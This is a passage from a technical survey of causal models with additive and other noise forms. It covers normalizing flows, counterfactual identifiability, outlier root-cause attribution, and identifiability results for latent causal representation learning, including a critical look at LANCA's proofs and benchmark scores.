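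If the noise can't be recovered, computing the density is harder. For W = (2X + N₂)² + N₃, we have to integrate over all values of N₂ to get the density of W given X, and a learning algorithm would have to do so for every observation.

J also contains the causal graph. The zero in the bottom-left corner means that exercise has no direct effect on weight loss. The inverse matrix, which converts noise into variables, has a 6 there because the noise in exercise reaches weight loss through calories. A network that maps noise to variables in a single step can't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, call this problem a shortcut and illustrate it with the same three equations. They avoid shortcuts by restricting each layer of the network to the arrows of the known graph.

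Sampling is also easy. We draw the noise terms independently and compute the variables in causal order. To sample under an intervention, we first replace one equation. For a counterfactual, we use the recovered noise instead of new draws.

### Flows and autoencoders

A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns simple random noise into data by an invertible transformation, so that it has an exact likelihood. In an autoregressive flow, each variable depends on its own noise and on the variables before it in a fixed order, as in a causal model. In the flow that Khemakhem and colleagues use, each variable has the form

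xⱼ = exp(sⱼ) nⱼ + tⱼ,

where sⱼ and tⱼ are functions of the earlier variables. This is a location-scale model, and with sⱼ = 0 it is an additive one. Developers usually change the order of the variables between layers to make a flow more expressive. Khemakhem and colleagues keep the same order throughout, since the order represents the direction of causation. Stacking several such layers still gives a location-scale model.

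A flow that can fit any distribution would fit equally well in every causal order, as the general structural equation does. Javaloy and colleagues allow such flows but require the causal order in advance. They prove that if a flow matches the data exactly, it recovers each noise term up to an invertible transformation of that term alone. Their proof first uses the conditional quantiles described in the first section to rewrite the causal model so that every variable increases with its own noise. This rewriting would turn Y = XN into Y = N and change its counterfactuals. Javaloy and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the equations are smooth and have smooth inverses, but one can't confirm from the data that the true mechanism never switches between increasing and decreasing in its noise.

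Khemakhem and colleagues tested how well their flow predicts the effects of interventions, using brain scans of 16 epilepsy patients. They fitted models to resting scans, then predicted activity in one brain region while electrodes stimulated another. The median absolute error was 0.586 for the flow, 0.655 for an additive noise model and 0.643 for a linear model, with standard deviations of about 0.05, so the advantage was modest. They tested counterfactuals only on simulated data, where they could compute the right answers.

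The likelihood is also useful for dividing data into groups. Rahmani and Frossard use it to compute how probable each causal graph is at each moment in a time series. They alternate between updating these probabilities and refitting the graphs.

When the causal variables are hidden, an autoencoder can combine this kind of likelihood with a causal layer. The autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. In *FlexCausal* (2026), the numbers represent concepts connected by a causal graph, and the model computes each concept's residual, the part that its parents don't explain. Training favours residuals that are probable under the model's noise distribution. Earlier methods usually assumed standard normal noise, whereas *FlexCausal* learns each concept's noise distribution with a separate flow. It also penalizes generated counterfactuals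 that violate the structural equations.

A flexible noise distribution helps less when the mechanism is itself flexible. An unrestricted monotone mechanism can turn normal noise into any continuous distribution, so assuming normal noise doesn't limit it. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) uses both standard normal noise and flows in its experiments to show that its theory doesn't depend on the choice. An additive mechanism can only shift the noise, so with normal noise it can't represent an outcome whose distribution given its parents is skewed.

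### Tracing outliers to their causes

Engineers can use recovered noise to find which part of a system caused an abnormal reading. In the exercise model, suppose someone has exercise 0.5, calories 6 and weight loss 18.5. The weight loss is 2.7 standard deviations above average, but the noise terms are 0.5, 5 and 0.5, so only the calorie noise is unusually large. It contributes 3 × 5 = 15 of the 18.5, while the exercise noise contributes 3 and the weight-loss noise 0.5. An investigator would therefore look for something besides exercise that affects calorie burning.

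With nonlinear functions, the contributions no longer add up. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers*, describe an earlier method that uses Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit. The method fits an additive model to normal data and recovers the noise behind the outlier. It then measures how much the outlier score changes when one noise term takes its observed value instead of a typical random one. The score is higher for rarer events. The method averages this change over all subsets of the other terms that could already have their observed values. With 20 variables, each term has more than half a million such subsets, so in practice people use a sample of them.

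Nguyen and colleagues instead train a network to estimate the gradient of the log density with respect to the noise, and add up this gradient along paths between typical noise values and the outlier's. Their method also covers location-scale noise, which matters when the size of normal variation depends on circumstances. A delivery five days late is alarming on a route where delays usually vary by a day, but unremarkable where they vary by ten. Dividing the residual by g distinguishes these cases, which an additive model can't do. The researchers report that their method was more accurate and faster than existing ones on simulated graphs and on data from cloud services and supply chains.

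### Can anyone check a counterfactual?

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that many counterfactual claims are "metaphysical" and that causal analysis should be limited to the effects of interventions. Alice receives only one dose at a time, so nobody can observe what she would have scored on another. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) notes that we likewise never see the noise under two different interventions at once, and that the methods it covers for finding causal graphs don't need any assumption about how the noise under one intervention relates to the noise under another. Likelihoods don't need such an assumption either, because they depend only on distributions.

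The missing information can matter a great deal. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) considers a binary cause and a binary effect. Each individual responds in one of four ways: the effect never occurs, always occurs, follows the cause or does the opposite. If a trial finds that 50% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it, the drug may do nothing for anybody, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. Any mixture of the two would give the same trial results.

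De Lara replies that people need counterfactuals to define harm, credit and fairness, and that French law grounds fairness only at the individual level. The proposed solution separates the distribution of outcomes under each intervention, which experiments can usually test, from the assumption about how one person's outcomes under different interventions are related. Analysts can then change that assumption without refitting the rest of the model.

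This reply explains why people ask counterfactual questions but gives no reason to believe a particular model's answers. If a court used an additive model to decide whether a treatment harmed Alice, its verdict would depend on an assumption about ranks that no trial could test. The answer is more credible when there is independent evidence for a monotone mechanism, as with network capacity and download speed. Otherwise it makes sense to report how much the answer varies between models that fit equally well. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a way to estimate the largest such disagreement for a trained network. In their tests, it was negligible for a model whose counterfactuals the data determine, and the method gave informative error bounds for a model whose counterfactuals the data don't determine.

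## Additive noise when the variable has no fixed scale

All the models so far describe variables measured in units such as degrees or kilocalories. Hidden causal variables have no units, because the mixing function can compensate for any change of scale. Varici and colleagues prove that observational data plus two different hard interventions on each hidden variable determine the variables and their graph. They allow general smooth mixing and don't restrict how noise enters the mechanisms. But the variables are determined only up to reordering and an elementwise transformation, so if the true variable is the angle θ of a robot's joint, a method may return e^θ instead. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that more interventions don't help, because each one corresponds to an intervention on the rescaled variables that changes the same number of them and produces the same images.

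Noise is additive on only one scale, apart from changes of unit or zero point. Assuming that hidden variables follow an additive noise model therefore partly restricts the mechanisms and partly chooses a scale on which to describe them. Data can contradict the claim that such a scale exists, but images alone can't show that it is the scale people use to measure angles or water levels.

### Which rescalings each form survives

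Suppose s = h(parents) + n, where the noise n is independent of the parents, and let ψ be a smooth invertible rescaling of s. By the earlier argument about measurement scales, ψ(s) can also have additive noise only if ψ″ is zero, which means ψ(s) = as + b.

That argument needs a parent that varies continuously. Suppose the only parent P is a switch with values 0 and 1, s = P + n, and ψ(s) = s + 0.1 sin(2πs), which is invertible but nonlinear. Adding 1 to s doesn't change the sine, so ψ(s) = P + [n + 0.1 sin(2πn)], and the noise is still additive. With only two settings, additivity also hardly restricts the mechanism. If one setting gives higher values than the other at every percentile, there is always a scale on which the two distributions differ by a constant shift.

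For multiplicative noise and a positive variable, the same argument applies to the logarithms, so log ψ(s) must be a straight line in log s and ψ(s) = cs^a. For example, if the side of a square has multiplicative noise, so does its area. If the noise takes both signs, s can be zero, where a power map has a slope of zero or infinity unless a = 1. The mixing function and its inverse must be smooth, so a = 1 and the only rescaling left is multiplication by a constant.

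If s has location-scale noise, s = f + gn, and the parents can change f and g separately, then ψ(s) has location-scale noise only when ψ is a straight line. This is because differentiating in f and in g shows that ψ′ and sψ′ must each equal a constant plus a constant multiple of ψ. If g is constant, the exponential map also preserves the location-scale form, because e^(f + gn) = e^f × e^(gn).

| Form | Rescalings that keep the form |
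|---|---|
| Additive | as + b |
| Multiplicative, positive | cs^a |
| Multiplicative, both signs | cs |
| Location-scale, f and g vary separately | as + b |
| Post-nonlinear | every invertible map |
| Any variable without parents | every invertible map |

Post-nonlinear models remain post-nonlinear under any invertible rescaling of their variables, because the last step of the mechanism is already an arbitrary invertible function. A variable without parents is pure noise, so rescaling it only changes the noise distribution, and its children's functions can undo the change.

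This also makes linearity partly a matter of convention. If s₂ = h(s₁) + n₂ and h is invertible, the mechanism is linear when a method learns h(s₁) in place of s₁.

Free scales also make causal direction harder to identify. With normal noise on a known scale, any smooth curved function is enough to identify the direction. If both scales are free, only the post-nonlinear conditions of Zhang and Hyvärinen apply. Under these conditions, with normal noise and an invertible h, the direction cannot be identified exactly when h(s₁) is normally distributed, however curved h is.

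### What the data can settle

A hidden variable has additive noise on some scale exactly when its mechanism is post-nonlinear. This condition rules out some mechanisms when the parents have many settings. The inland and coastal towns described earlier have equal median temperatures but different spreads, so no scale makes their noise additive.

In *Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that hidden variables can be recovered using data from environments in which the mechanisms change. With additive noise, they recover each variable up to a shift and a rescaling. With post-nonlinear mechanisms, they recover it only up to an invertible map, which they prove by moving the final distortion into the mixing function and applying the first result. Both theorems use the same data and find the same variable. They differ only in whether the "true"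 variable is the one before or after the distortion.

Some quantities are the same on every scale. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this for the strength of a causal influence. They cut the arrow from a parent to its child, feed the child an independent copy of the parent, and measure how much the new distribution differs from the original using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a normal X with variance 1 and Y = 0.8X + N, with noise variance 0.36, the divergence is 0.51 nats, and it stays the same if a method returns e^X and e^Y instead of X and Y. The coefficient 0.8, however, applies only on the original scale. Predicting what would happen if X were set to 2 also requires knowing which value of the learned variable corresponds to 2.

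Counterfactual images don't depend on the scale either, as long as each mechanism is monotone in its noise. An increasing map leaves every outcome at the same percentile, and the earlier counterfactual formula uses only the percentile.

### An encoder that removes the arrow

*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (Ong, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses additive noise to learn causal variables from a single collection of images, without interventions or labels. In its method, LANCA, an encoder turns each image into a few numbers z, and further networks predict each number from its parents in a learned graph. Training pushes the residuals z − f(parents) towards independent standard normal noise. Many autoencoders add random noise to z, but LANCA doesn't, because that noise would mix with the mechanism's noise in the residuals.

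Ong and colleagues prove that if a learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable that has parents, and both variables have additive noise, the function must be a straight line, as in the additive case above. They assume that the learned graph is correct and that each learned parent is a rescaled version of one true parent. The theorem therefore applies only after a method has completed the larger task of separating the hidden variables from one another.

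The proof also has a gap. Ong and colleagues argue that the learned noise has zero derivative with respect to the parents because it is statistically independent of them, but independence doesn't imply this in general. In the earlier example with X equal to 1 or −1 and N standard normal, XN is independent of X, yet for a fixed N it changes sign whenever X does. The conclusion still holds because ψ is monotone, which makes the learned noise a function of n alone.

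They prove too that additive noise can't separate the hidden variables by itself. Suppose that s₁ = n₁ and s₂ = s₁² + n₂, and that the encoder returns z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = s₂ − s₁². For three images it might give:

| Image | s₁ | s₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

The decoder can add z₁² back to z₂ and produce exactly the same images, so the code loses no information. But z₂ equals n₂, which is independent of z₁. The learned variables fit an additive noise model with no arrow between them, although s₁ causes s₂. If s₁ were the size of a ball in a tank and s₂ the water level, z₂ would be the part of the water level that the ball's size doesn't explain. This code is the spurious ICA solution from the first section. A hard intervention on s₂ would expose it, but LANCA has no interventional data.

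LANCA's objective includes a penalty on arrows. The true solution and this false one can reconstruct the images equally well and give equally independent residuals, so the false one scores better because it has no arrows. The standard normal target also permits other false solutions. Rotating a pair of independent standard normal variables gives another such pair, so each learned variable could be a mixture of both noise terms.

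Ong and colleagues accept that false solutions exist but argue that training doesn't find them in practice. They say that learning the graph and the functions together often leads to an empty graph too early, so they keep the arrow penalty at zero at the start of training.

Liu and colleagues point out that, even with data from several environments, an encoder can absorb any part of a causal effect that is the same in all of them. If s₁ contributes 5s₁ to s₂ in one environment and 3s₁ in another, subtracting 3s₁ from s₂ leaves an effect of 2s₁ in the first and none in the second. To rule this out, they assume that the parents have no influence on the variable in at least one environment.

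### Pendulum and Flow

*CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced two collections of simulated images that Ong and colleagues use. In Pendulum, the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light each affect the position and length of a shadow, so the causal graph has four arrows. In Flow, the size of a ball affects the height of the water in a container, and the water height and a hole affect the outflow, so the graph has three arrows.

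To make the data fit their assumption, Ong and colleagues added normal noise to every variable with parents, with a standard deviation equal to 10% of that variable's own. In the original Flow data, noise entered through the gravitational acceleration, according to *Structural Disentanglement of Causal and Correlated Concepts* (2024). By Torricelli's law, water leaves a hole at speed √(2gd), where g is that acceleration and d is the depth of the water above the hole. Noise in g therefore multiplies the speed, and it would be additive only in the speed's logarithm.

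They also chose every method's settings using the true values of the hidden variables. For LANCA and CausalVAE, they kept the settings whose learned variables shared the most information with the true ones. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this and say it compares what the methods are capable of, since nobody has a reliable way to choose settings without labels. The scores therefore don't show how well the methods would work for a user with unlabelled images.

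Two measures compare the learned graphs with the true one. The structural Hamming distance (SHD), which was used earlier but not named, counts wrong arrows. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) introduced the structural intervention distance (SID), which counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph implies a wrong formula for the effect of intervening on the first variable on the second. The table gives averages over ten runs. The last row isn't in Ong and colleagues' comparison but follows from the definitions.

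| Method | Pendulum SHD | Pendulum SID | Flow SHD | Flow SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANCA | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| CausalVAE without labels | 5.3 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| CausalVAE with labels | 7.4 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Graph with no arrows | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

LANCA has the lowest errors of the three methods, but on Flow an empty graph has lower SHD and SID. On Pendulum, LANCA's SHD equals the empty graph's, and its SID is 5.5 against 6, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of 1.5 between runs. CausalVAE is also a weak baseline. In another experiment, on brain-scan signals, Liu and colleagues found that it produced a fully connected graph every time.

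*The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) warns that SHD can be misleading because, when the true graph is sparse, an empty graph can score better than a denser one that contains many true arrows. A score of 4.0 therefore doesn't mean that LANCA found nothing, but it does limit how much LANCA can have found. Four variables form only six pairs, so a score of 7.4 is possible only if a reversed arrow counts as two errors, one missing and one extra, whereas Peters and Bühlmann count it as one. The SHD is then the number of true arrows, minus the correct arrows drawn, plus the wrong ones. On Pendulum, LANCA therefore drew as many wrong arrows as correct ones on average. On Flow, with Yang and colleagues' three arrows, it drew on average 1.3 more wrong arrows than correct ones.

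The evidence that LANCA finds the variables themselves is stronger, at least on Flow. There, the mutual information between each learned variable and its matched true variable averaged 1.12 for LANCA, 0.38 for CausalVAE without labels and 0.43 for FactorVAE, an autoencoder that makes its variables as independent as possible. CausalVAE with labels reached 2.22. On Pendulum, LANCA scored 1.00, about the same as CausalVAE without labels and below FactorVAE's 1.21.

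LANCA also scored close to zero on Flow for the mutual information gap, which is high when a single learned variable carries most of the information about each true one. Ong and colleagues attribute this to LANCA modeling dependence between variables, since the measure favors models that learn independent ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because CausalVAE with labels also models dependence and had the highest score, 0.77.

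None of these scores tests the theorem about straight lines. Mutual information doesn't change when a nonlinear invertible function is applied to a variable, and the graph measures don't depend on scale. Pearson's correlation, which Liu and colleagues use, would be more informative because it is highest when the learned variable is a straight-line function of the true one.

### CANDLE

The third collection, CANDLE, has photorealistic images of objects against real backgrounds and six labelled factors, including the object's size, colour and rotation. These factors don't cause one another, but the scene makes some combinations more common. For example, a large object doesn't fit in some rooms. LANCA scored 0.80 for keeping a learned variable stable when other factors change, well above the other methods. It scored 0.52 for keeping different factors in separate learned variables, against 0.43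 for CausalVAE and 0.27 for FactorVAE, although Ong and colleagues chose every method's settings to maximize this score. In a test of whether changing one learned variable changes only the intended image feature, all methods scored low, and LANCA (0.061) did about as well as the best alternative (0.062).

These results support LANCA as a method more than they support additive noise. The six factors have no arrows between them, so there are no mechanisms among them to model with additive noise. Unlike the other methods, LANCA also has a noise-free encoder, and the comparison doesn't separate the encoder's effect from that of the additive equations.

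### Useful bias or arbitrary convention

Ong and colleagues treat additive noise as an inductive bias, an assumption that steers training towards some solutions over others. If they are right, the assumption should improve recovery when the noise is additive on some scale, and help less or do harm when it isn't. Researchers could test this by training LANCA with and without the additive equations, keeping the encoder the same, on data where noise enters in several ways. The Flow result is the most encouraging evidence so far, but Ong and colleagues made that noise additive themselves.

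Additive noise can also be an arbitrary convention, like measuring temperature in Celsius. If the mechanisms are post-nonlinear, some scale makes their noise additive, and switching to that scale doesn't change the images, causal influences or counterfactuals. For a positive hidden variable, assuming additive noise is then equivalent to assuming multiplicative noise, because taking the logarithm turns multiplicative noise into additive noise. But recovering the variable "up to a straight line" is then a weaker result than it sounds, because it holds only on the scale where the noise is additive. In the original Flow data, the variable with additive noise would be the logarithm of the outflow speed, and a scientist who mistook it for the speed itself would get ratios and differences wrong.

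Both views can be right, since a convention about scale may still make training easier. A few labelled images could show whether the convention matches the physical scale. If the learned variable is a straight-line function of the measured one, two labelled images are enough to convert it to physical units, and a third can be used to check the result. If the relation is an unknown curve, the conversion needs labels across the whole range.

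## Which latent variables can be recovered under each noise assumption

LANCA's false solution, in which the encoder subtracts a causal effect and leaves independent variables, can fit a single image dataset as well as the true solution does. Any theorem that guarantees recovery of the latent variables has to rule out such solutions, which theorists do by restricting the noise, the mixing function or the environments.

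The table compares the main results. All of them assume unlimited data, a graph without loops and an invertible mixing function. The last column gives the number of datasets needed for a chain of three hidden variables, Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃.

| Noise and functions | Mixing | Data | What can be recovered | Datasets for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | General | Two hard interventions per variable | Each variable up to an invertible rescaling; the graph | 6 |
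| Normal additive noise, linear functions | Linear or general | Observational data and one hard intervention per variable | Each variable up to a constant factor; the graph | 4 |
| Normal additive noise, linear functions | Linear or general | Observational data and one soft intervention per variable | Which variables are ancestors of which | 4 |
| Normal additive noise, nonlinear functions | Linear | Observational data only | The noise terms, up to mixing within a layer of the graph | 1 |
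| Any | General | Unspecified soft changes | Links between variables, without directions | 9 |
| Normal additive or location-scale noise, nonlinear functions | General | Unspecified soft changes | The graph; each variable up to mixing with some of its parents | 13 or 14 |
| Additive noise from an exponential family | General | Changing noise, and an environment where each variable's parents have no influence | Each variable up to a shift and a rescaling; the graph | At least 7 |

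### No assumption about the noise

Suppose two image datasets come from hard interventions on the same hidden variable V. Both draw V from a normal distribution with variance 1, but the mean is 0 in the first dataset and 1 in the second. The density of an image is the product of one factor per hidden variable and a factor for how much the mixing function stretches volume. Only the factor for V differs between the datasets, so dividing the second density by the first cancels the others, and the log of the ratio is V − ½. A researcher can estimate this log ratio from images alone, for example by training a classifier to tell the datasets apart, and so recover V up to a rescaling.

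Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this cancellation to prove the first result in the table. The log ratio must either always increase or always decrease with V, so that each value of V gives a different ratio. The interventions must be hard, because otherwise the factor for V would depend on V's parents and the ratio would mix them with V. Once the variables are known, the graph can be recovered too, since a hard intervention on a variable removes its dependence on its causes but leaves its effects dependent on it.

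The researcher must know which two datasets target the same variable, but not which variable it is. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) proves that two hard interventions per variable are enough even if the researcher doesn't know how the datasets pair up.

With only one hard intervention per variable, the interventional data have to be compared with observational data, and the ratio for a variable with parents then also depends on those parents. For two hidden variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that such data are still sufficient to recover them, apart from special cases. Their proof has to exclude a false solution that swaps the interventions, treating a change to the cause as a change to the effect. This solution can fit the data only if the ratio between the effect's new and old mechanisms has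 the same distribution with and without an intervention on the cause. They argue that independently chosen mechanisms would almost never satisfy this condition, much as additive noise models can be reversed only in exceptional cases.

The experiment used 50 simulated systems with two hidden variables and fitted a separate normalizing flow for each possible graph and assignment of interventions. In most cases, the correct combination gave the highest likelihood on new data. Only this combination produced learned variables whose correlation with the true ones was close to 1. The simulated mechanisms were linear with normal noise, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's main advantage, which is that it allows any mechanism.

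### Linear functions with normal noise

For linear models, half as many interventions are enough. Suppose that exercise E, calories C and weight loss W from the opening example are all hidden, with C = 2E + N₂, W = 3C + N₃ and noise variances of one. Up to a constant, minus twice the log density is

E² + (C − 2E)² + (W − 3C)².

A hard intervention that makes C an independent standard normal variable replaces the middle term, (C − 2E)², with C². The log ratio of the two densities is half of (C − 2E)² − C², which contains two squares. An intervention on E changes only the E² term, so its log ratio contains a single square. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) use this difference in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* to find the variables without parents, then work down the graph from them.

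For calories, the log ratio only shows that C is one of the combinations of C and E. The hard intervention identifies which one, because in that dataset C + cE is independent of E exactly when c is zero.

Squires and colleagues assume linear mixing and prove that one hard intervention per latent variable is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary for recovering them. In their example, Z₂ causes Z₁, and the only intervention reduces the variance of Z₂ to a quarter of its original value. The two observed variables have variances of 20 and 13 and a covariance of −16 before the intervention, and variances of 8 and 6.25 and a covariance of −7 after it. A model with no arrow between the latent variables gives the same values, so these data are not enough to determine whether Z₂ causes Z₁.

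Soft interventions reveal less. Suppose the intervention on calories only lowers the effect of exercise from 2 to 1. The variable C′ = C + cE then follows a linear model in both datasets, with coefficients 2 + c and 1 + c. Since W = 3C′ − 3cE + N₃, replacing C with C′ adds an arrow from exercise to weight loss. The chain and the graph with the extra arrow fit the data equally well, so the data determine only that exercise is an ancestor of weight loss.

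An intervention that changes only the noise is even less informative, because setting c = −2 then removes the arrow from exercise to calories in both datasets. This is the spurious ICA solution again. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) shows that if every intervention changes only the noise, any causal graph fits the data.

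Using more soft interventions can make up for their weakness. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) proves that, for linear models and soft interventions on one variable at a time, the number needed can grow with the square of the number of variables. The paper also introduced the term "general environments" for data in which nobody controls what changes.

Buchholz and colleagues extend the result on hard interventions from linear mixing to general mixing. The log ratio of two image densities doesn't depend on the mixing function, so it is still a quadratic function of the hidden variables. Buchholz and colleagues prove that the quadratic functions from all the interventions determine the hidden variables up to a linear map, so the argument for linear mixing applies.

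Buchholz and colleagues allow general mixing but need the noise to be normal. Squires and colleagues use only variances and covariances, so their proof works for any noise in a linear model. Buchholz and colleagues give a counterexample showing that their own result fails if the noise can have any distribution. They concede that linear functions with normal noise are a restrictive assumption, but argue that it is a reasonable approximation in many settings.

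Their method trains a neural network to distinguish each interventional dataset from the observational one, with a final layer that has the quadratic form above. They tested it on simulated systems with ten hidden variables, about 20 arrows and 100 observed variables. The average correlation between true and learned variables was 0.98, compared with 0.62 for a standard variational autoencoder. The learned graphs had 1.6 errors on average, compared with 18.6 for an empty graph. To get these graphs, they set the number of arrows to the expected number, which a user wouldn't know. But the method also ranked true arrows above false ones almost perfectly. In a harder test, the hidden variables were the coordinates of ten balls in an image. The correlation was 0.89, and the graphs had 11 errors, compared with 37 for an empty graph.

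These simulations shifted each variable's mean as well as cutting it off from its parents. The theorem doesn't require the shift, but the network trained poorly without it. When only the variances changed, as in the experiments of Squires and colleagues, the same kind of network reached a correlation of 0.05. Buchholz and colleagues attribute this result to an objective with many poor local solutions. The mixing in these data was linear, and a version restricted to linear decoding reached a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for the method of Squires and colleagues.

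Sample size is another obstacle. Squires and colleagues fitted their model to lung cancer cells carrying the normal version or one of ten mutations of the gene KRAS. They then recovered the fitted model from data they simulated from it, but they used between one million and 100 million samples.

### One dataset and no interventions

In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024) prove that some information about latent variables can be recovered without interventions if the causal functions are nonlinear, the noise is additive and normal, and the mixing is linear. They build on a property that Rolland and colleagues used for observed variables, that the second derivative of the log-density with respect to a variable without children is constant.

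Take two hidden variables, A and B = A² + N, where A and N are independent standard normal variables. We observe only unknown linear combinations of A and B. Moving through the space of hidden variables in the direction (a, b), the second derivative of the log density is

a²(−1 + 2B − 6A²) + 4abA − b².

The second derivative is constant only if a is zero, so we can search the observed data for a direction in which it doesn't vary. This is the direction in which the observations move when B changes and A stays fixed. Any linear combination of the observations that doesn't change in that direction depends on A alone, which gives us A up to a constant factor. The method can recover B only as a combination such as B + cA, but regressing that combination on A gives the curve A² + cA, and the residual is the noise N.

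For larger graphs, Welch and colleagues compute the matrix of second log-derivatives at every data point and subtract the average matrix from each. They then search for directions h that satisfy hᵀJh = 0 for every resulting matrix J, with each new direction perpendicular to those already found. This search is a standard optimization problem with quadratic constraints, and the directions it finds belong to the leaves. Removing the leaves and repeating the search recovers the graph one layer at a time, where a variable's layer is the length of its longest path to a leaf. Regressing each layer on the layers above it leaves linear combinations of that layer's noise terms.

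Variables in the same layer can't be separated. Suppose that exercise affects both calorie burning and thirst, that neither of these affects the other, and that their noise terms are independent and normal with equal variances. The sum and difference of the noise terms are then also independent and normal. So the sum and difference of calorie burning and thirst also follow an additive noise model with exercise as their cause, and a method could return them instead. Welch and colleagues show that other mixtures also follow such a model when the variances differ. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem would rule out these mixtures for non-normal noise, but the search for a constant second derivative relies on normal noise.

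In simulations with a chain of four variables, Welch and colleagues first supplied the exact second derivatives, and the average correlation between true and recovered noise terms was at least 0.999. When they estimated the derivatives from data, it fell to between 0.36 and 0.45, and increasing the sample from 1,000 to 50,000 didn't help. These scores are no better than chance, since a random combination of four independent noise terms with equal variances has an average absolute correlation of about 0.42 with any one of them. Welch and colleagues nevertheless say that the method can still learn the variables in this case. The theorem is useful for showing what information the data contain, but recovering that information requires much better estimates of second derivatives than the two standard methods they tried can provide.

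### Soft changes that nobody specified

In many experiments, several hidden variables change at once, nobody knows which ones, and none is fully cut off from its causes. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie et al., 2025) gives the example of RNA interference, which reduces a gene's expression without necessarily switching it off.

*Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (2024) analyses such data under general mixing, without assuming a particular form of noise. It uses the fact that two variables are independent given all the others exactly when the mixed second derivative of the log density with respect to them is zero everywhere. If a learned representation fits the data and two of its variables are independent given the rest, this derivative is zero in every environment. The chain rule expresses it as a weighted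 sum of derivatives of the log density with respect to the true variables, plus a volume term. The weights describe how the true variables depend on the learned ones, so they are the same in every environment, as is the volume term.

Subtracting one environment from the others removes the volume term. If the remaining derivatives vary in enough independent ways, the weighted sum can stay at zero only if every weight is zero. In that case, no true variable can depend on both learned variables.

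For the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, the sum contains three first derivatives, three second derivatives and two mixed derivatives. There is no mixed derivative for Z₁ and Z₃ because they are independent given Z₂. Eight independent differences require nine environments. Among the representations that fit, the method picks the one with the fewest links between variables.

This recovers the moral graph, which links each variable to its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The links are undirected because a mixed second derivative is the same in either order of differentiation.

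Ng and colleagues recover causal directions from third derivatives of the log-density. In the example with B = A² + N, differentiating twice in B and once in A gives 0, but differentiating twice in A and once in B gives 2. With normal additive noise, the second derivative with respect to a leaf is constant, so its derivative with respect to any variable is zero. With normal location-scale noise, the second derivative is −1/g², where g is the noise scale. This depends only on the leaf's parents, so only its derivatives with respect to variables other than the parents must be zero. Ng and colleagues prove that this is still enough to recover the directions.

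The algorithm fits a model with as few links as possible and picks out a leaf, a variable with no children. The variables linked to the leaf must be its parents, so the arrows point from them to the leaf. The algorithm then keeps these arrows fixed and repeats the process with the remaining variables.

The collider Z₁ → Z₂ ← Z₃ shows how much the noise assumption adds. Its moral graph is a triangle, so without an assumption about the form of the noise, each learned variable may depend on all three true ones. With normal additive noise, Ng and colleagues recover both arrows, as well as Z₁ and Z₃ up to a rescaling. The learned Z₂ may still contain its parents, because Z₂ + Z₁² also has additive noise and the same parents as Z₂. If Z₂ caused a variable that Z₁ doesn't affect directly, mixing Z₁ into Z₂ would add an arrow, and the preference for fewer links would rule it out.

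More derivatives have to vary, so the method needs more environments. The formula of Ng and colleagues gives 14 environments for the three-variable chain, compared with nine for the moral graph. But their list of derivatives has only 12 entries for the chain, so 13 environments would be enough. The functions also can't be linear in every environment, because all the third derivatives would then be zero.

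The experimental evidence is thin. Ng and colleagues plot true against learned variables for two graphs with three variables each and give no summary scores. The plots match the theorem, with two variables recovered cleanly and the third mixed with a parent. But they simulated the causal functions with piecewise linear neural networks, whose third derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The proof relies on those derivatives, so the method may work for reasons that the theorem doesn't cover.

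### Effects that change between environments

Liu and colleagues recover the noise terms first, then the causal variables. They assume that each noise term has a distribution from a two-parameter exponential family, such as the normal, gamma or beta family, and that the parameters differ between environments. If the 2n parameters for n hidden variables vary independently across 2n + 1 environments, results from nonlinear ICA identify the noise terms up to order, shift and scale. Additivity makes the map from noise to images invertible, as those results require.

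Knowing the noise isn't enough to identify the latent variables, because the false solution that removes the arrows between them recovers the same noise. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that each variable has an environment in which its parents don't influence it. In that environment, the variable equals its own noise plus a constant. The mixing function is the same in every environment, so identifying the variable there also identifies it in the others.

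This condition resembles a hard intervention, except that its target need not be known and other mechanisms may change at the same time. So even with additive noise, this approach still requires cutting the arrows from a variable's parents. Only variables that meet the condition can be recovered. Their parents don't have to be recoverable, because the variables' own noise is known regardless.

The approach began with linear functions and normal noise, the setting of *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An early version of the paper's result needed up to 65 environments for ten variables. *Identifiable Latent Polynomial Causal Models through the Lens of Change* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to 21 and allowed polynomial functions, but it requires every coefficient to change between environments. If one stays fixed, the mixing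 function can absorb its term.

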